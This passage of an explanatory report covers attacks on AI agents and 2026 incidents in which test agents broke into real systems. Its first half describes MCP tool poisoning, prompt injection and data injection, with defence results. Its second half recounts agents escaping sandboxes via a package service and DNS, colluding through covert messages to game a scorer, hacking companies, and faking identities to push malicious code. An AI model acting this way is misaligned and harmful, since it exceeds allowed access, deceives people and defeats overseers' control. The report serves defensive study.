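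The same kind of attack has worked against Microsoft Copilot. Chhabra and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let a malicious email trigger the release of sensitive data without any action by the user.

### Tool descriptions that mislead or change

An attacker who runs an MCP server can put instructions in a tool's description, a technique known as tool poisoning. These instructions can influence the agent even if it never calls the tool, because the model still reads the description.

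In April 2025, Invariant's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* demonstrated a delayed version of the attack. A malicious server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, then changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The new description misled the agent into using a separate, trustworthy WhatsApp server to send the user's message history to the attacker. The WhatsApp server worked correctly throughout, so changing its code would not have prevented the leak.

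The host application should guard against altered tool descriptions by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and asking the user again when it changes. Pinning a local server to one version of its package also helps, but the operator of a remote server can change its tools at any time, so the host needs to check the fingerprint each time the client reloads the tool list. Neither measure protects a user who approves a description that was malicious from the start.

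### A server that uses another user's rights

An MCP server with many users must use the right person's credentials for each request. GitHub's server failed to do this in lockdown mode, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026). The flaw affected versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 when they served several users over HTTP.

The server decides whether to withhold an issue by checking with GitHub whether the repository is private and whether the issue's writer may change its code. It set up the component for these checks only once, with the first user's credentials, and then used it for everyone. If Alice connected first, the server checked Ben's repositories with Alice's access. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the result could be wrong whenever the two had different access, and the server could then pass a stranger's text to Ben's agent. If Alice's token expired, the checks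 failed for all users until someone restarted the server.

Positive Technologies gives the flaw a severity of 6.0 out of 10, and Docker Scout lists no known exploit. Operators need a version later than 1.1.1. MCP's token rules could not have prevented the mistake, because both users' tokens were valid and meant for this server. The server has to make each check with the requester's token. Running a separate server process for each user would also keep their credentials apart.

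### Ordinary flaws and malicious packages

MCP servers and clients also contain the usual programming errors. The security company Aikido lists a different authorization error in lockdown mode, which GitHub fixed in version 1.0.3.

A more dangerous flaw affected mcp-remote, a program that connects host applications to remote servers they cannot reach directly. The software company JFrog disclosed it in July 2025 as CVE-2025-6514, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. During login, the server gives mcp-remote the address of a web page to open. A malicious server could supply an address that made mcp-remote run a command on the user's computer, without any tool call or mistake by the model. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

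A sandbox around each server or connector limits this kind of damage. If mcp-remote had run in a container without the user's files, the attacker's command would have had access to little except the login tokens stored there. The sandbox must let mcp-remote communicate with the user's browser, which it uses for login. Rashidi describes AgentBound, which gives each MCP server a list of permissions, much as Android does for apps, and generates the list automatically from the server's source code.

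Some packages are harmful by design. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the company Postmark, was sending its developer a hidden copy of every email. The first 15 versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line that made the copies. Koi estimated that the package was downloaded about 1,500 times a week. The developer removed it from the npm registry, but users still had to uninstall their own copies and change any passwords they had sent by email.

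A sandbox would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the server needed access to Postmark to send email and the hidden copies left through the same service. Checking the agent's arguments would not have helped either, because the package added the extra recipient after it received the call. An operator would have had to inspect the server's outgoing requests or read the code before upgrading.

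To estimate how common such problems are, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers with a general code analyser and a scanner made for MCP. They found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. These rates are rough because automatic scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws. The sample also excludes companies' private servers, and the rates count every server equally, however widely it is used.

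### Which defence would have stopped which attack

The table applies each defence to four of these cases.

| Defence | GitHub leak | Changed description | mcp-remote | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | yes, if it covers one repository | only if the WhatsApp login can be restricted | no | no |
| Pinned server | no | yes, if the application also pins descriptions | no, and it can delay the repair | yes, until the user upgrades |
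| Sandbox for each server | no | no | limits the damage | no |
| Gateway that checks arguments | yes, with a one-repository rule | yes, with a list of permitted recipients | no | no |
| User confirmation | if the user notices | if the user notices | no | no |
| Untrusted data cannot choose actions | yes | not if the planner trusts descriptions | no | no |

No defence covers every case, and pinning a version can prolong exposure to a known flaw. The table leaves out the flaw in GitHub's handling of multiple users because fixing it depends on the server's developers.

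### Checking arguments and asking the user

A gateway can examine a call's contents as well as the tool's name. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added such a check to its remote server. It scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and blocks those that contain a secret, such as a key, unless the user overrides the block. In the Gemma example, the check would stop the agent from publishing a Hugging Face token if the check recognised the token, but it would let the unpublished results through because they do not look like a secret.

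Rashidi reports that in a test of Open Agent Passport, a policy checker, a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. This result holds only if nobody has compromised the checker and the operator has written the right policy.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests several defences against an attack that contains no obvious instruction. The attacker formats text so that the model mistakes part of it for trustworthy information from the tool, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent then continues the user's task using false data.

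The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one case, an agent mistook a stranger's comment for advice from the project's maintainer and proposed to run the command in it. The agent asked for approval, but the reasons it displayed repeated the false attribution. A user would have had to check the comment on GitHub to discover the deception. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports.

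Choi and colleagues measured the attack using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, bank accounts, chat and travel services. They ran 96 ordinary tasks, 108 attacks with false data and 935 older attacks with hidden instructions, all with GPT-5.2.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
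| filter on incoming text | 50.0% | – |
| second model reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% | – |
| plan made before reading any data | 40.7% | – |
| random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| rules for tool calls (Progent) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

The older attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of cases even without an added defence. This shows that training has greatly improved resistance to familiar attacks, but that little of this improvement carries over to a new one. The reviewing model flagged 14 of the 108 false-data attacks for a person to check, but gave the right reason only once, so its explanations could have misled that person. The study is limited because it tested one model in simulated services and assumed that attackers knew how the agent formats its data.

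### How CaMeL separates planning from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, aims to prevent hidden instructions from adding actions, whether or not a model can recognise them. It develops a proposal that Simon Willison made in 2023 for two models with different rights. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the results of the tools.
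2. An interpreter, ordinary software with no language model in it, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
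5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

For the researcher's request to look through the public issues, the plan might be:

```python
issues = list_issues(repo="gemma-tools")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these reports", issues)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted text can make the summary false, but it cannot add a call that reads the private repository, because the privileged model finished the plan before the issues were fetched.

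The labels are necessary because an attacker can also misuse a call that is already in the plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to send Bob a document when his address is in some meeting notes. Planted text in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can block sending the document or require the user's approval first. For the GitHub leak, a policy could similarly forbid putting text from a private repository in a public pull request.

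Someone has to write and maintain these policies. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen, but this requirement worries him because users understand security policies poorly and soon tire of approving exceptions. CaMeL's planner also trusts the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description could still change the plan.

### CaMeL's results, and what later tests found

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, the figure in the first version of DeepMind's paper. According to the revised version, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

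Other researchers have since found much greater drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested CaMeL through an adapter. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attacks after its selected benchmark cases failed against a recent model.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
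| *SecureClaw* | – | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, strict mode | 49.1% | 0% | 36.5% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The tests used different models, settings and attacks, so they do not show that CaMeL has become worse. Part of the difference may come from the tools' documentation. The privileged model has to write code to handle tool results it has never seen, so DeepMind added exact descriptions of each tool's output. Plans will fail more often in tests that leave these descriptions out.

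CaMeL's security also depends on how it is configured and implemented. In the study by Choi and colleagues, CaMeL without any policies let 25.0% of the false-data attacks through, because the attacks fooled the quarantined model. The normal mode still let 23.1% through, because a bug removed the labels from values that this model extracted. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Only the strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped every attack.

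A weaker defence may suit some operators better. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of tasks. The paper's attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the two defences may differ by only two successful attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a cheaper defence of its own, also found that the median task with CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

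### Several agents, and tasks that change along the way

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database and another sent messages. Each agent used CaMeL. A coordinating agent put a summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database became part of a user's command, and the messaging agent emailed the data to an outsider.

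The researchers then ran 949 attack cases against each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded once agents had to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without added defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model tested.

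On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Keeping the channels separate lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss may continue to shrink.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner can't look at the screen before it writes the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add an action to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could still make the agent follow a branch that clicked a malicious link.

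CaMeL checks each call against its policies while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks every path through the plan before the first call, which can catch some mistakes earlier. For example, it can reject a plan that would break the rule "get approval before disconnecting a computer". This step cannot account for what the tools will return.

Most of the failed tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues failed because the agent discovered from a result that it needed another step, and its plan didn't allow for one. This limitation matters little for sending a document or summarising issues, but in the Gemma task each experiment depends on the last one's result, and an error message may require a repair that nobody foresaw. An agent that can respond freely to what it reads is more useful for such work, but what it reads can then also influence which tools it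 calls.

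## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies while evaluators were testing how well they could hack. Unlike in the attacks on MCP tools, no outsider had misled the agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed such break-ins. UK AISI has disclosed a related case, in which agents tried to deceive real people and plant harmful code in a public project. OpenAI's agents first had to escape a closed environment, but most of the others already had internet access.

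Evaluators often run these tests without the filters that block hacking requests in released products, because they want to know the most a model can do. The sandbox then has to prevent harm that the filters would normally stop.

### A closed environment with one permitted service

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during runs of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a command line and Python, and separate network rules were meant to keep the container off the internet. Agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let the containers contact one internal service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory downloaded it from a public registry, stored a copy and passed it on.

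This arrangement made installations more reliable and meant that containers did not have to contact public registries themselves. But Artifactory had the internet access that the containers lacked, so the isolation depended on Artifactory doing nothing for an agent except deliver packages. Artifactory also linked runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, many of which used the same login. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, point out that Artifactory does not separate the activity of different users (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

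Agents misused the service to send each other messages and to reach the internet. To send messages, they needed only the permissions required to install packages. To reach the internet, they had to exploit flaws in Artifactory, including some that JFrog did not know about. OpenAI's rules against direct connections were more effective. On July 9, they stopped an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container.

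Even if an allowlist has only one entry, an agent that can misuse the permitted service may reach whatever that service can reach. Claude Cowork's filter had a similar weakness, which let an agent upload files to an attacker's account through a permitted address. An operator could instead load the package service with packages beforehand and cut it off from the internet. To also stop agents in different runs from passing messages through the service, the operator would need to give each run its own copy or make the service strictly read-only.

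The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), sees the same conditions in ordinary use. People's personal agents run separately but share email, chat and documents, and Green argues that this gives a worm (a program that spreads by itself) everything it needs.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package service |
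| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service, and around this time an internal team notices unusual activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which continues |
| July 4–7 | The service fails under the agents' activity, OpenAI rebuilds it, and the tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
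| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about activity in its own systems |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and discloses the incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

The June alert was for scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but advised that the run could continue. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, which may explain why the responders showed so little concern.

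After the outage in July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and reported the flaw to JFrog. However, the incident response leaders did not yet know how important the agents' messages were. The repair closed a known route but left the containers connected to a service with internet access. Agents reached an outside website less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

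OpenAI already had software that checked some models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it mainly monitored the coding agents used by OpenAI's own staff. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's fixes, so this claim rests on the company's own analysis.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert two days later came from a separate incident in which agents attacked OpenAI's research systems. The agents escaped a container through a recently published flaw in the host's Linux kernel. gVisor and microVMs make this kind of escape harder.

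While investigating that attack, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the intrusion.

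### What the agents reached and what they were looking for

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They obtained production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. They also copied some private test data, including a file from a user's account. They went from running a first command on a single worker to having high-level access to several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

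OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents from July 8 onward. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The counts are approximate because the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

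The reports differ on the motive. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built such a check. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems more likely for the agents that already had their answers. In either case, the agents were trying to score well on the test, and neither report suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

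Faulty tasks were an important cause. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and at least some of these appear to be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Difficulty may not explain all of this difference, because agents probably also worked longer on the tasks they didn't solve. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the exchange. A time limit might therefore have reduced the problem even on impossible tasks.

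### Tests in which the connection was open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often Claude misuses an open connection, because Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had one.

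All six runs used test environments built by Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude's task was to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of text, but the prompt did not limit where it could look. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

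In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not properly reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. It broke in and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's public registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic could initially contact had not noticed anything.

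Anthropic then found a fourth incident through a wider search, which covered 481 million transcripts according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic first searched automatically for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. At least six months therefore passed before Anthropic found it.

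Other developers had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular had also told this model that it was offline. The model exploited a basic weakness and used credentials it found to operate the site.

Less is known about Meta's case. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the statement very brief and vague. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. One of them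 said the model had changed the other company's internal systems.

According to Willison, Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The total number of incidents remains unclear. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not give a number in its published findings.

### The UK institute's runs with live internet access

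UK AISI, which develops Inspect, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents needed to download tools and that the institute wanted conditions close to those of a skilled human attacker. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, in 122 runs across seven models. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

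In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their combined 44 runs.

The difference between the models is less certain than these rates suggest, because one agent took most of the actions in a single long effort, and an agent's conduct depended partly on which agents had run before it. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that this agent had left behind, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

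In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It then invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases avoiding harm depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The activity began on July 25. Nobody was watching the agents' actions as they happened, so the institute didn't discover it until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. The institute then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

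### What the models were told and what technology enforced

| Test | Boundary stated to the model | Boundary enforced by technology |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | a general prompt, plus a task to be solved through a given weakness | no direct internet connection, but access to a service that had one |
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | a simulation without internet access | no barrier to the internet, by mistake |
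| Irregular's test of a Meta model | unclear | no barrier to the internet, by mistake |
| Irregular's test of Gemini | unclear | access to real companies' systems |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | which simulated networks were in scope and which systems were not, but no rules for using the internet | separation from the institute's systems, with the internet open on purpose |

In Irregular's tests, falsely telling the model that it was offline probably did more harm than saying nothing about internet access. Such exercises normally include realistic company names and login pages, and a model that believes it is offline has reason to treat everything it can reach as part of the simulation. The false statement therefore weakened any evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic accepts that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said the internet was available.

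UK AISI's prompt was incomplete, although it did not claim that the agents were offline. The agents were allowed to attack certain simulated networks and had an internet connection for downloading tools, but nobody had told them what else they could or could not do with the connection. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. The institute had not expected to need them, partly because the developers had already trained the models to behave well.

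In the Hugging Face case, the technical restrictions matched the rules much more closely. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents off the internet and had blocked every direct connection, but the agents got out through the one exception to this isolation.

### Configuration errors or the models' conduct?

Irregular maintains that its cases involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In July, Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as its developers intend. Claude had been told to attack, Anthropic's own prompt had given it a false belief, and it used a connection that had been left open. A properly closed network would have prevented every break-in that began with a misconfigured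 connection.

The misconfiguration was therefore a cause, but not necessarily the only one. Anthropic's three models had the same kind of open connection and the same false information, yet they acted differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns that the incidents involved different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison.

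A false belief about the network explains UK AISI's runs less well, since nobody had told the agents they were offline. According to Schneier on Security, the agents at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the real GitHub, but UK AISI says it cannot be certain when they understood that their actions had real effects. Some agents had wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that they could not solve the task within the rules, but others misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

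The case that the agents' own conduct was a cause is strongest at OpenAI, where no one had left a connection open and the agents had to look for flaws in a service that was supposed to confine them. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought doing so would help the others find ways to cheat. Of 533 agents active in the exchange while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part.

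OpenAI traced some of this conduct to training. Because of faults in the training environments, a model that could not complete a task with the tools provided sometimes succeeded, and was rewarded, by searching its surroundings for another way. This searching became more common over the course of at least one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also found that the model had learned in rare cases to send messages through improvised channels, and that more serious exchanges, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

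Anthropic tested this explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. The model then tried to break out of sandboxes and attack companies in simulations where another language model made up the results of every tool call. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can produce such conduct, but it does not prove that this caused the real incidents.

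Anthropic first explained the incidents as a failure of operational security. By the end of August, it had added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos 5's recklessness worries the company most.

OpenAI's tests after the incident show that a model's behavior can depend strongly on its configuration. When models attempted ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has not shown that the same instructions would have restrained hundreds of agents encouraging each other to cheat.

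Configuration determined whether an agent could reach a real system, but its training and instructions influenced what it did there. Configuration errors therefore do not fully explain the incidents, even in Anthropic's cases. Evaluators still have good reason to fix the configuration first, because they can check a network connection before the test begins. They cannot rely in the same way on an unreleased model behaving well when the test is meant to find out what it will do.

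The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter about Meta's incident that misconfigurations are unacceptable when so much is at stake. The office called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents.

### What each organisation changed

OpenAI began by removing the agents' access. In the first hours of July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The company blocked the ExploitGym tests, removed Artifactory from the environment and required a microVM for every research run. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack.

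In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single part of the system. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI now blocks these runs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some tasks need. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the internal services that agents can still contact. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network rules.

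OpenAI also now uses monitors to check models' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and the most serious alerts reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. Even after these changes, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions in September through DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. OpenAI then redesigned its training environment.

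Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. A search of recent internal tests found other misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model had compromised a system outside the sandbox.

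Anthropic now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API, and the API key stays outside. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
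- The prompt says which targets and actions are allowed, and it phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the run and stops it if the model goes beyond that scope.

UK AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, which it says its other tests already had. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it will check that tasks are correctly described and can be solved by the intended route. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left on the site, and it is auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

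According to OpenAI, Irregular paused the affected tests, fixed the faults and added safeguards. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was unintentionally available in a few interactions. It is preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Meta has said that it is investigating. Neither Meta nor Google has described its repairs in as much detail.

The organisations have not settled how much internet access a realistic test needs. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, says in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that evaluators must get as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. He and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to online environments, including the internet. Anthropic does not rule this out for unreleased models, but first wants to work out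 with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model exceeds its scope.

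## OpenAI's training environment without live internet access

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had removed live internet access from such runs and given the agents other tools. The agent's search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to open public search engines directly, which failed. It then discovered that, because of a configuration error, the DNS service in its environment forwarded queries to the internet, and it used this to send questions to a public chatbot.

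Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* gives the timing, based on a report that OpenAI's alignment team published five days later. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

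According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's targets from August called for an alert within 30 minutes and a pause if staff could not dismiss a serious alert within another 30. The alert came in time, but if staff classed it as serious, the run continued for well over an hour longer than the targets allowed.

OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited DNS queries to approved domains and record types. It also decided not to resume training that model. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, eleven days after the incident. That day, it restarted reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts) and internal use of the models.

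### The layers around one agent

OpenAI described its new environment on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Much of the design is older than the September incident. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the model got out of an offline environment that was already in place. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen that environment.

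Several barriers now surround an agent's code, and each one limits what the agent gains by breaking through the one before.

| Layer | What it limits | Where an agent is if it breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted container | the rights of the agent's code | in the virtual machine |
| Light virtual machine | access to the host's kernel | on the host |
| Identity controls, traffic filters and separate network zones | which internal services and machines the agent can use | elsewhere in the cluster |
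| Network and cloud perimeter | connections between the cluster and the internet | on the internet |

The first two layers deal with the kind of escape OpenAI had in July, when agents got out of a container through a flaw in the host's kernel. If an agent reaches the host, identity controls and network zones can stop it from using the host's connections and credentials to get into other systems.

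Unlike the other layers, the perimeter surrounds the whole cluster, so an agent with full control of a host still has no direct route to the internet. This would have mattered in the Hugging Face case, where the agents' containers had no internet connection but a service inside the cluster did.

A separate system stops a run when it detects dangerous activity. Because it does not block any route, its value depends on how fast it works. This system was the part that failed on September 20.

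### A stored web to practise on

Many of OpenAI's models are for agents that use the web, so it can't simply remove the web from training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives the example of Dots, agents that browse and operate apps for their users. OpenAI therefore built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of web pages it has saved and indexed. Agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer. They can search the collection and use applications without affecting a real website, and they may communicate only with agents OpenAI has authorised.

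An agent given the blog-post task again would have to find the answer among the stored pages. If OpenAI saved the right ones, the agent can practise much the same search as on the live web, but otherwise the task may have no solution. The agent in September looked for another way out after its search tool failed, and many of the tasks behind the Hugging Face attack may also have been impossible. Gaps in the stored web could therefore encourage the behaviour that the closed network has to contain, unless OpenAI checks that each task has an answer in the collection.

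### The connections that remain

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI kept some of the environment's connections to outside networks for metrics, logging and authentication. Staff need metrics and logs to see how a run is going and what the agents are doing, and authentication to control who and what may log in.

These connections create the same problem as the package service did in July. In later tests, OpenAI's red-team agents, which searched for weaknesses, gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since installed patches, tightened the network limits and informed the vendors.

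Removing the services would close these routes but also leave staff with less information about the agents. In September, monitoring revealed the DNS gap.

### The red-team exercise

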